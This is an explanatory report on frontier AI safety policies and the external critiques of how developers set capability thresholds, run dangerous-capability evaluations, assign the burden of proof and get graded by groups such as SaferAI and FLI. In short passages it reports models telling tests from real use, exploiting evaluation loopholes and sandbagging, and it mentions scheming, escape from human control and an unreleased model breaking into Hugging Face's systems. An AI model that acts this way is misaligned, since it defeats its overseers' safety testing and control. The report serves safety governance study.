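# External critiques of the evidence behind frontier AI safety policies

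## What do frontier safety policies promise, and what evidence do they call for?

A frontier safety policy, also called a safety framework, is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk from its most capable models. The three best-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Catastrophic risks include a terrorist releasing a pathogen made with a model's help, automated attacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems escaping human control. Most of the commitments are voluntary, although California and the European Union now attach some legal duties to them.

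METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI (2023) followed in December, and the version list on Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* begins in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with published policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation SaferAI, also counted twelve.

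Developers revise these policies often. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, is the ninth since 2023 and took effect on 8 July 2026. The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), 3.1, added an earlier warning level for less extreme risks in April 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April 2025, appears to be still in force in December 2026 but will probably be replaced soon. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the document, after an unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

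### The if-then structure

Most of these policies center on a conditional promise. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, known as a capability threshold, the developer must have stated safeguards in place. Anthropic (2026), in a post on the third version of its policy, explained that it chose this form because the risks do not exist yet when the developer writes the policy, and they can arrive fast. A developer can put off costly safeguards until a model requires them, provided the developer notices when one does.

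Under Anthropic's current policy, a model crosses the threshold for known biological and chemical weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and then use it. The policy then calls for a set of measures known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Separate programs called classifiers scan users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material, though vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic's staff and outside bounty hunters keep trying to break the safeguards. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. Anthropic switched these protections on in May 2025 and found the cost to the company reasonable.

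Stelling and colleagues describe the same structure in risk management terms. A developer picks measurable indicators of risk and of how well its safeguards work. When the risk indicator crosses a set threshold, the safeguards must meet a matching standard, and if they cannot, the developer should pause. Each pair of indicators should be based on a risk tolerance, which is the greatest risk the developer will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. Without one, outsiders have no fixed reference for judging whether the safeguards are good enough.

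Few policies are that complete. METR found that nine of the twelve include capability thresholds, eight include conditions for halting development, and seven state an intention to bring out a model's full abilities during testing.

### From a feared harm to a decision

Several steps separate the fear of a pandemic from the decision to release a model, and someone has to use judgement at each one.

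The developer first turns the harm into a threat model, a plausible account of who could cause it and how. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with little training. Google DeepMind's version, as METR quotes it, concerns actors with low to medium resources, while Meta has separate scenarios for small unskilled cells and for well-resourced expert groups. The choice of actor matters because a model that barely helps a beginner could still be very useful to a team with doctorates.

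The capability threshold sets how much help a model can give with a harmful task before the help is considered too much. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to carry out the task compared with the other tools that person could use. The result depends on the baseline. In the policy texts that METR collected, OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures against a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. A developer that compared each new model with last year's models would find a small uplift every year, even if the total had grown large. The thresholds also depend on what counts as "significant" or "meaningful" help, which none of these baselines defines.

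Then the developer needs a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something that could contribute to catastrophic harm. Nobody can ethically run the real experiment, so every test is a stand-in. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, METR lists three: trials of how much the model helped novices, tasks that automated parts of acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of biology research questions. Someone has to judge how much success on any of these tests indicates about a real attempt to build a weapon.

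An evaluation's result depends on elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts, training and number of attempts that testers use to bring out everything a model can do. Testers can easily do too little of it. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low, but it had not run the tests with those techniques.

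The developer may use the results to make a rule-out claim, a statement that the model has not reached the threshold. Such claims usually appear in the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, which includes its safety test results. The role of judgement is most visible at this step. In February 2026, Anthropic ruled out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its threshold for automated AI research, but added that doing so with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Reviewers with access to much of the same evidence can also reach different conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in July 2026, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

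A threshold can even depend on a forecast. Anthropic's current threshold for AI research is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. In the system card for its newest model, dated one day earlier, Anthropic had concluded that this model alone did not meet the threshold, though it noted that the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the system card would have missed the announcement, which was the more important of the two.

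The last step is deciding whether to go ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make this decision by weighing the remaining risk against the benefits. They may also appeal to marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what other developers' models and existing tools already pose. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the decision.

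A developer can set out the whole chain as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues describe the usual arguments: the model lacks the dangerous ability, the safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. A rule-out claim is part of the first argument, and a developer that can no longer make that claim has to show that its safeguards work or that its model is trustworthy.

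### Why ruling out is harder than showing

A model that completes a difficult task in a test has shown that it can do that task. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or the tester may have written a poor prompt, withheld a useful tool or given up too early.

Repeated testing can still miss a capability. Suppose a model succeeds on any one attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. The chance of *n* failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 per cent, the model will fail a hundred times in a row about 37 per cent of the time, and a tester might well conclude that it cannot do the task. A user who made five hundred attempts would have a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, though the user would still have to recognise the success. This calculation covers only bad luck, and repetition cannot make up for a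 test that leaves out the right tools.

A model's behaviour can also make a test unreliable. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A model might also deliberately hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

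This asymmetry has a limit, however. A success proves only the ability that the test measured and does not settle whether the model could cause real-world harm. Anthropic faced this problem in biology. Its models now pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results do not make a strong case that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial was finished.

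Developers therefore often have to act before they know whether a model has a dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its policy, in a forthcoming model named Astra. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold because, given suitable tools and access, it could find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing it from stage to stage.

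### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on the burden of proof, meaning who must produce evidence and what everyone assumes in the meantime. Frontier safety policies assign this burden in three ways.

A policy can require evidence of danger before the developer has to act. Amazon's policy appears to come close to this. In the passage that METR quotes, the company says it will apply safeguards when evaluations demonstrate that a model has crossed a threshold. Read literally, the passage requires no action after an inconclusive test, so poor testing leaves a developer with fewer obligations than good testing would.

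A policy can instead require the developer to show safety before it proceeds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks below acceptable levels. The original 2023 policy included a promise to pause if adequate measures were not ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under such commitments, doubt about the safeguards is a reason not to proceed. But someone must first decide whether a model is capable of catastrophic harm, and a developer could still assume it is not until a test shows otherwise. Anthropic says that in unclear cases it has applied the safeguards as a precaution.

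The remaining option is a duty to report the risk, whatever it turns out to be. Anthropic has relied on this approach since it rewrote its policy in 2026. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall risk from its models, considering threats, abilities and safeguards together. It must acknowledge when it considers the risk significant in absolute terms, even if its own marginal contribution is small. When evidence is inconclusive, the company includes it in the report and may proceed if it explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk.

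In practice, developers mix these. In the passages that METR reproduces, OpenAI's policy requires the strictest safeguards only once a model is found to have reached a threshold. The company may not then deploy the model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk.

### What is in dispute

Outside critics say the policies' thresholds are vague. Stelling and colleagues found that they often rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. Critics also say that developers rarely practise precommitment, which means stating before a test which result would lead to which conclusion and action, and that the evidence behind many rule-out claims is too weak to support them. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected that the sections on safeguards generally left out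 how much assurance OpenAI required, so that the policy "isn't much of a commitment".

The main reply is that a stricter burden of proof would make the policies either unworkable or empty. Anthropic argues that the science of evaluation cannot yet give decisive answers, and it concedes in its current policy that it cannot specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The company therefore largely accepts the critics' account of the evidence but disputes their remedy. Anthropic says that one company may be unable to put some safeguards for more capable models in place alone, and that it could have kept its old promises only by defining those safeguards so that compliance was easy. It also argues that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

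## Who grades the policies, and by what standard?

Critics who call the evidence behind these policies weak do not all judge it by the same standard. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, compares the policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. AI Lab Watch, a one-person project, listed actions that would help prevent an AI catastrophe and tracked how far each company had taken them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts for letter grades. METR describes the policies and reviews some of the companies' risk assessments but does not give grades.

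### Scoring the written commitments

The most detailed assessment is SaferAI's, which Stelling and colleagues published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026. They scored twelve policies against 65 criteria from a framework that SaferAI published early in 2025. The framework adapts risk management from aviation, nuclear power and finance to AI.

The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company finds risks, including ones nobody has listed yet, and works out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurable thresholds follow from that. Risk treatment covers safeguards, evidence that they work and continued monitoring. Risk governance covers who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

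A policy can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion. Zero means the policy does not mention the subject, 25 means it covers the subject in part, with few details, and 50 means it describes a structured approach with important gaps. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider". A company can meet the criterion on qualitative risk tolerance, for instance, by naming a number of deaths or describing a scenario for each area of risk.

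One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. The authors also published more than 100,000 words of notes explaining the scores, with quotations from the policies, so anyone who disputes a score can look up the reasons for it.

The study's main results, in per cent, are as follows.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
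|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 18 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 18 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 16 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 10 |
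| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Median | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Peer ceiling | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 | 54 |

The overall score is the plain average of the four dimensions. Anthropic's is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25, which rounds to 34. This means that, on average, the policy falls between "partially" and "moderately" addressing what the scorers were looking for, not that it removes a third of the risk.

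The scores are also ageing. The authors assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and the company has since rewritten the document.

### What companies have already put in writing

Stelling and colleagues judge AI companies by the standards of industries such as aviation, which learned from decades of accidents. They largely accept that this may seem unfair to a young industry, calling their benchmark aspirational and saying that low scores may be natural at this stage. They defend the comparison by arguing that some AI harms could be irreversible, so developers may not get the chance to learn from accidents, and that regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries.

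The peer ceiling, a more modest benchmark, is the score a company would get if it copied the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve policies. That score is (47 + 39 + 54 + 75) / 4 = 53.75, or 54 per cent, three times the median.

The better figure for the overall ceiling is 54 per cent, although the study's discussion and conclusion give 51. The lower figure is based on a ceiling of 28 for risk analysis and evaluation. But 28 is OpenAI's score, the best by any single company in that dimension, and a combination of the best provisions from several companies should normally score higher. The best component scores in the appendix are 23 for setting a risk tolerance, which makes up 35 per cent of the dimension, and 48 for putting it into practice, which makes up the other 65 per cent. Together they give a ceiling of 39.

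The gap between median and ceiling is widest in governance, where the median is 20 and the ceiling is 75. AI companies could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had. In risk analysis the ceiling is only 39, and the authors suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet. This matters for the dispute over the burden of proof, because a developer has little excuse for lacking an auditor but a better one for failing to say what probability of catastrophe it accepts and how it would measure that.

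The ceiling is weaker evidence of what companies can do. Of the 65 best scores, 24 come from companies outside the five that the authors count as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The authors acknowledge that a company with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish, because it faces less pressure to carry them out. The ceiling also takes the highest of twelve scores on every criterion, so a single overly generous score can raise it.

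### Grading what companies do

SaferAI's scorers ignored system cards and research papers. They reasoned that a policy commits a company to future conduct, while a paper may describe something it did only once. The drawback is that a company with careful practices but a thin policy scores badly, and a company that breaks its promises can score well. The scorers cite xAI as having broken a promise when it released Grok 4 without a model card, although its policy committed it to sharing evaluation results.

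Google DeepMind made a similar complaint about an earlier release of SaferAI's ratings, saying that they did not take all its safety efforts into account, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The company had scored twice as high as Meta in the previous round, in October 2024, but in this one Meta scored higher. Between the two rounds, Meta had published a new policy and SaferAI had stopped counting documents other than the policies, so the reversal has at least two possible causes.

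In AI Lab Watch's scorecard, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) rated the conduct of seven companies in seven categories. He gave the most weight to risk assessment (27 per cent) and to preventing scheming (21 per cent), in which a model covertly works against its developers. In July 2025 Anthropic scored 27 per cent overall, Google DeepMind 21, OpenAI 17 and Meta 5. The scorecard reflects Stein-Perlman's stated worry that powerful AI will cause an existential catastrophe. In one category, for example, he scored companies on their planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety proves difficult. Google DeepMind scored 26 per cent there, Anthropic 14, and OpenAI and Meta zero.

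In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman expressed unease about the numbers and described the scorecard as mostly a collection of information. One reader called the percentages guesswork and asked what a score of 37 per cent would mean. Stein-Perlman defended the numbers as much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. The scorecard is now a historical record, because Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, leaving open whether to return or hand it to someone else. A companion site about the companies' dangerous-capability evaluations has not been updated since that month either.

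The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the fourth edition of its ongoing *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July 2026. The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to whistleblowing and lobbying. FLI's staff gathered public documents and news reports up to 3 June 2026 and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded the domains in which they had expertise and could weight the indicators as they liked. FLI averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

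This method can catch companies failing to do what they promised, which SaferAI would miss, because FLI's risk assessment domain covers only assessments that companies have carried out. But FLI still depends on what companies disclose. It says it cannot independently verify their claims and often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also keeps the seven reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much they disagreed.

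### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

All three assessments put Anthropic first, but they disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind.

| Company | SaferAI (policies only) | AI Lab Watch (July 2025) | FLI (summer 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 27% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 17% | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 21% | 5% | D+ (1.32) |

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each grader counts, though they quote a slightly later AI Lab Watch score of 20 per cent for Google DeepMind. Meta's policy makes more explicit commitments to risk modelling and to monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary phrases, such as a provision that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two graders also give credit for safety research and model documentation, which SaferAI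 leaves out. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the assessments complement rather than contradict each other.

The scope of the evidence probably explains most of the difference, but not all of it. One of FLI's six domains deals only with the published frameworks. For that domain, FLI uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, but its own panel assigns the grades. The panel still placed Google DeepMind (C) above Meta (C−). In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the gap was wider, at C+ against D+. Experts who looked at much the same kind of material therefore ranked the two companies in the opposite order from SaferAI, which suggests that their judgement also mattered.

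Changing one score could also reverse SaferAI's own ranking of the two companies. Before rounding, Meta's dimension scores average 21.25 and Google DeepMind's 20.5. The criterion on using and publishing risk models makes up 4 per cent of the total (a quarter, times 40 per cent, times 40 per cent). Meta scored 50 on it and Google DeepMind 25. If Google DeepMind had also scored 50, its total would have risen by one point to 21.5, putting it ahead of Meta. SaferAI concedes that the line between those two scores is not always sharp.

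The weights also matter at the top of the table. Without the governance dimension, OpenAI would average 32.7 per cent and Anthropic 29.3, while Meta and Google DeepMind would tie. A commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short counts for only 3.25 per cent of the total, compared with 5 per cent for covering the known risks. Someone who considers a firm promise to stop the most important part of a safety policy would weight the criteria very differently.

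The finding that every company scores low is much more secure than the ranking. No company scores above 49 per cent in any of the four dimensions, so reweighting them could not lift a company's total above 49 per cent. Only different criteria or much more generous scoring would produce a good mark.

The agreement among the three graders is less impressive than it looks because they are not independent. FLI borrows from SaferAI, and it also uses and adds to AI Lab Watch's record of the companies' safety research.

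### Whether a policy would work if a company followed it

SaferAI checks whether a policy contains a commitment, but not how good the commitment is. A company can earn marks for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to identify a dangerous model in time.

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung's *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes seven criteria for judging a policy's substance, with grades from A to F. Credibility and robustness concern whether the policy would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company is likely to follow it, and transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders can check.

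The credibility criterion comes closest to a standard of evidence. Graders look for a clear causal account of how the policy's threat models, thresholds, evaluations and safeguards would together keep risk acceptable. They then consider what empirical evidence supports that account and whether relevant experts believe it. They give expert agreement less weight than empirical evidence because experts may be biased.

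The feasibility criterion is relevant to the developers' main reply to their critics, that a stricter standard would be unworkable. Graders consider whether the science needed to meet a commitment exists, or will exist in time, and whether anyone has done anything similar. A policy can therefore lose marks for promising too much. SaferAI's criteria don't test feasibility, so a policy might score higher with an ambitious promise that nobody could keep than with a modest one the company could meet.

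Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung did not grade any policies with their rubric, which Stelling and colleagues describe as proposed but not applied. Alaga and colleagues suggested three ways to use it: a survey of independent experts, ideally more than twenty; a Delphi study, in which experts grade the policies, discuss their reasons in a workshop and may then change their grades; and an audit by people with access to confidential information. Auditors would learn the most but would need the company's cooperation. FLI's panel resembles the survey but has only seven people.

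The most relevant criteria are also the hardest to apply consistently. Two readers can usually agree on whether a policy mentions an internal auditor, but they may well disagree on whether its safeguards would stop a bioterrorist, which few people have the expertise to judge. The paper proposing the rubric acknowledges that its criteria are hard to measure objectively and that graders may struggle to tell neighbouring grades apart. SaferAI's scores are easier to check, but they are weaker evidence of whether the policies would prevent harm.

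The rubric's authors also advise against giving a policy one overall grade, partly because the criteria are unlikely to be equally important. A policy with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would not deserve praise, but a simple average would make it look respectable. FLI's results show how much information a summary grade can leave out. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between the last two editions because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28. Over the same period, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B−, even though the company had withdrawn its earlier commitment to pause, a change FLI urged it to reverse. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on weakened commitments of this kind, which Anthropic's grade did not reveal.

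### What the graders have at stake

SaferAI helped write one of the policies it scored, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in footnotes. That policy, from the United Arab Emirates technology company G42, came third with 24 per cent, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The high rank might mean that SaferAI gave good advice, or that a policy scores well when its writers know the criteria. The effect on the wider findings is small. G42 has the only management risk committee that scored well and the strongest commitment to external audits, but leaving it out would lower the peer ceiling by only about 1.5 points, based on the published weights.

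SaferAI has a less obvious interest in the results because it is testing companies against its own proposal. Three of the study's authors helped write the framework that supplied the criteria. A company could lose marks for managing risk well in a different way, although the scorers accept alternative approaches on some criteria.

FLI campaigns on AI policy, and its index partly rewards agreement with its aims. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered FLI's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. A company could reasonably decline both and still test its models carefully. But both indicators are in the information sharing domain, so they do not affect the grades for safety frameworks or risk assessment.

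METR helped to originate the policies that it now examines, and Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung credit it with a crucial role in making them popular. Its comparison of the twelve policies records which of them contain common elements, such as a timetable for evaluations or a procedure for updating the policy. It also notes differences, such as NVIDIA's and Cohere's emphasis on risks in particular fields of use rather than only catastrophes. The comparison is useful for finding out what a policy says, but a policy can count as containing an element whether its commitment is vague or precise. An organisation that promoted the idea might also be slow to conclude that it has failed. However, METR judges evidence mainly in its reviews of particular risk assessments, where it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic.

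## Are the capability thresholds too vague to test?

Most capability thresholds depend on words like "meaningful" or "significant", so two people who agree about every test result can still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. To be testable, a threshold has to specify who is using the model, what they are trying to do, what they could do without the model, how large an improvement counts and how testers will measure that improvement.

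A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The policy defines novices as people with a basic technical background in a relevant field, and it compares the model's help with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. But it does not define "meaningful" or specify a test result that would show whether a model has reached the threshold.

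### Making "meaningful uplift" measurable

A developer could fill those gaps with a trial like this one (the figures are invented). It recruits 200 people with science degrees but no laboratory experience and gives them a harmless task that requires similar skills to the dangerous one. Everyone may use the tools available in 2021, and a randomly chosen half may also use the model. Graders who do not know who had the model judge who succeeded. The model crosses the threshold if it raises the success rate by at least ten percentage points.

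Suppose that 5 of the 100 people without the model succeed, and 12 of the 100 with it. The rise is seven points, which is below the ten-point limit. But chance matters a lot in groups this small, and the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 15 points. A developer that goes by its best estimate will conclude that the model is below the threshold. A developer that has to rule out a ten-point rise cannot do so, and one that waits for proof of danger does not have it, because the trial has not even shown that the model helps. If the true rise is seven points, ruling out ten would take about 650 people in each group. The threshold therefore also has to specify who bears the burden of proof, or the same trial could support opposite decisions.

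Many of the choices remain arbitrary, including the ten-point limit. The developer could have recruited people with doctorates, allowed more time or picked another harmless task, and nobody knows exactly how success on that task relates to success with a weapon. If the developer had set the limit as a ratio, a model that more than doubled the success rate would look far more alarming. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute increases, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Outsiders can dispute these choices once they are written down, though writing them down does not justify them.

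### Deriving the limit from a risk tolerance

SaferAI proposes working backwards from the amount of risk that society will accept. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out the paired indicators on which SaferAI later based its scoring. A risk indicator might be a model's score on hacking tasks, and a safeguard indicator might be how often users get round the protections. Once a developer has set its risk tolerance and the threshold for one indicator, the threshold for the other follows.

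Suppose, for example, that ten groups a year would try to use a model to build a weapon, and that the model would raise each group's chance of success by one percentage point. Without safeguards, the model would add about 0.1 successful attacks a year. If the tolerance is 0.01 a year, the safeguards have to prevent 90 per cent of the added risk. If a later model raises each group's chance by two points, they have to prevent 95 per cent, and a developer that cannot achieve this should pause. The weakness of this calculation is that the number of groups is a guess. If a hundred groups would try, the safeguards would have to be 99 per cent effective even for the earlier model.

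In a fictional example of the kind of rule Campos and colleagues want, a model that scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must have a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent a year. Experts would choose the tasks by judging which ones a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of a successful attack by, say, ten percentage points. Campos and colleagues concede in a footnote that such links between test scores and risk are still hard to establish.

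Older industries do have tolerances of this kind. The US aviation regulator's limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance for AI too, but want companies to publish their own figures in the meantime.

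### What the companies have specified

Stelling and colleagues applied the scheme to twelve policies, and eight scored 10 per cent or less on quantitative capability thresholds. No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, or documented how it had arrived at a risk tolerance. None scored above 10 per cent on measurable targets for deployment safeguards, such as requiring that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to bypass them succeed.

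The better policies specify how much harm they are meant to prevent. xAI's figure for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Outsiders can at least see and question the difference between the two damage figures, which is a factor of more than a hundred. But neither company gives a probability, so a reader cannot tell whether either would accept a one in ten chance of such an event or only a one in a million chance.

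OpenAI's capability thresholds vary widely in precision, as three of them show.

| OpenAI threshold | Who acts | Task | Comparison | Size of effect | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | A novice using the model | Create a known threat | Tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" | No deciding test |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | The model, with tools but no human help | Find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems | None | "Many" systems | No deciding test |
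| AI self-improvement, Critical | The model | Produce a generational improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 | The pace of 2024 | One fifth of the time, for several months | Time taken |

The self-improvement threshold is the most measurable. A model can cross it by speeding up AI progress fivefold for several months, with each new generation of models taking perhaps four weeks. OpenAI describes this criterion as a lagging indicator, since the company could confirm it only after those months had passed. Under the policy, OpenAI would then have to halt further development unless it had already specified adequate safeguards. A model can also cross the threshold by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which might give an earlier warning but is not defined numerically.

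OpenAI uses numbers inside the company, but its policy does not list them. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", which are scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold, and its staff must set a target for how well each safeguard works. The final decision about a capability also rests on "holistic judgment".

Security against theft is easier to specify. Google DeepMind uses security levels from the research organisation RAND, which describe how hard a model would be to steal, and explains why it matches each level to particular capabilities. It scored 50 per cent on quantitative security targets, while ten of the twelve companies scored zero. But its threshold for AI research became less precise when it dropped a numerical example that had appeared in an earlier version.

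SaferAI's findings about OpenAI still apply because the company has not yet replaced the version of its policy that SaferAI scored. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Its threshold for known weapons still depends on whether a model can "significantly" help, but its threshold for AI research now specifies a doubling in the pace of progress.

A vague threshold can still lead to action. The cybersecurity threshold does not specify how many systems count as "many", yet OpenAI applied it to Astra in August 2026. Before confirming that Astra was at the Critical level, OpenAI paused internal work with it wherever that work did not meet stricter security requirements. The wording was clear enough for OpenAI to recognise that Astra was very capable at hacking. It was much less useful to outsiders trying to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had placed at the High level,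 was already close to Critical.

### Proceeding without stating the risk

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, raises a broader objection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, published the paper in April 2025, but its authors present the objection as their own view, not the institute's. They examined five companies' policies and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or how it would estimate that risk.

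They argue that a policy can fail because staff don't foresee a dangerous ability, tests miss it, or the safeguards don't work. A company that goes ahead without estimating the chances of these failures is acting as if they were small, and the critics find nothing in the policies to support that assumption. To illustrate the problem, they add the missing qualifications to the companies' own sentences. For instance, they insert "we believe" where Anthropic wrote that its security and deployment standard was appropriate for all its current models.

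How reliably a test detects an ability matters most when the test finds nothing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and its tests would detect the ability 80 per cent of the time and never give a false positive. After a negative result, the chance that the model has the ability is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90), or about 2 per cent. If the tests would detect it only half the time, the chance is about 5 per cent. Either figure might be acceptable for some harms and far too high for others, but readers can't judge this if the developer says only that the model is below the threshold.

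Collman and colleagues argue that even if a company's figure is bound to be wrong, publishing it would let other people see and correct the error. They would accept even a rough estimate of the chance of catastrophe from causes nobody has thought of, since a 20 per cent chance calls for very different decisions from a 0.2 per cent chance. They also point out that NASA publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the levels of risk at which it would stop.

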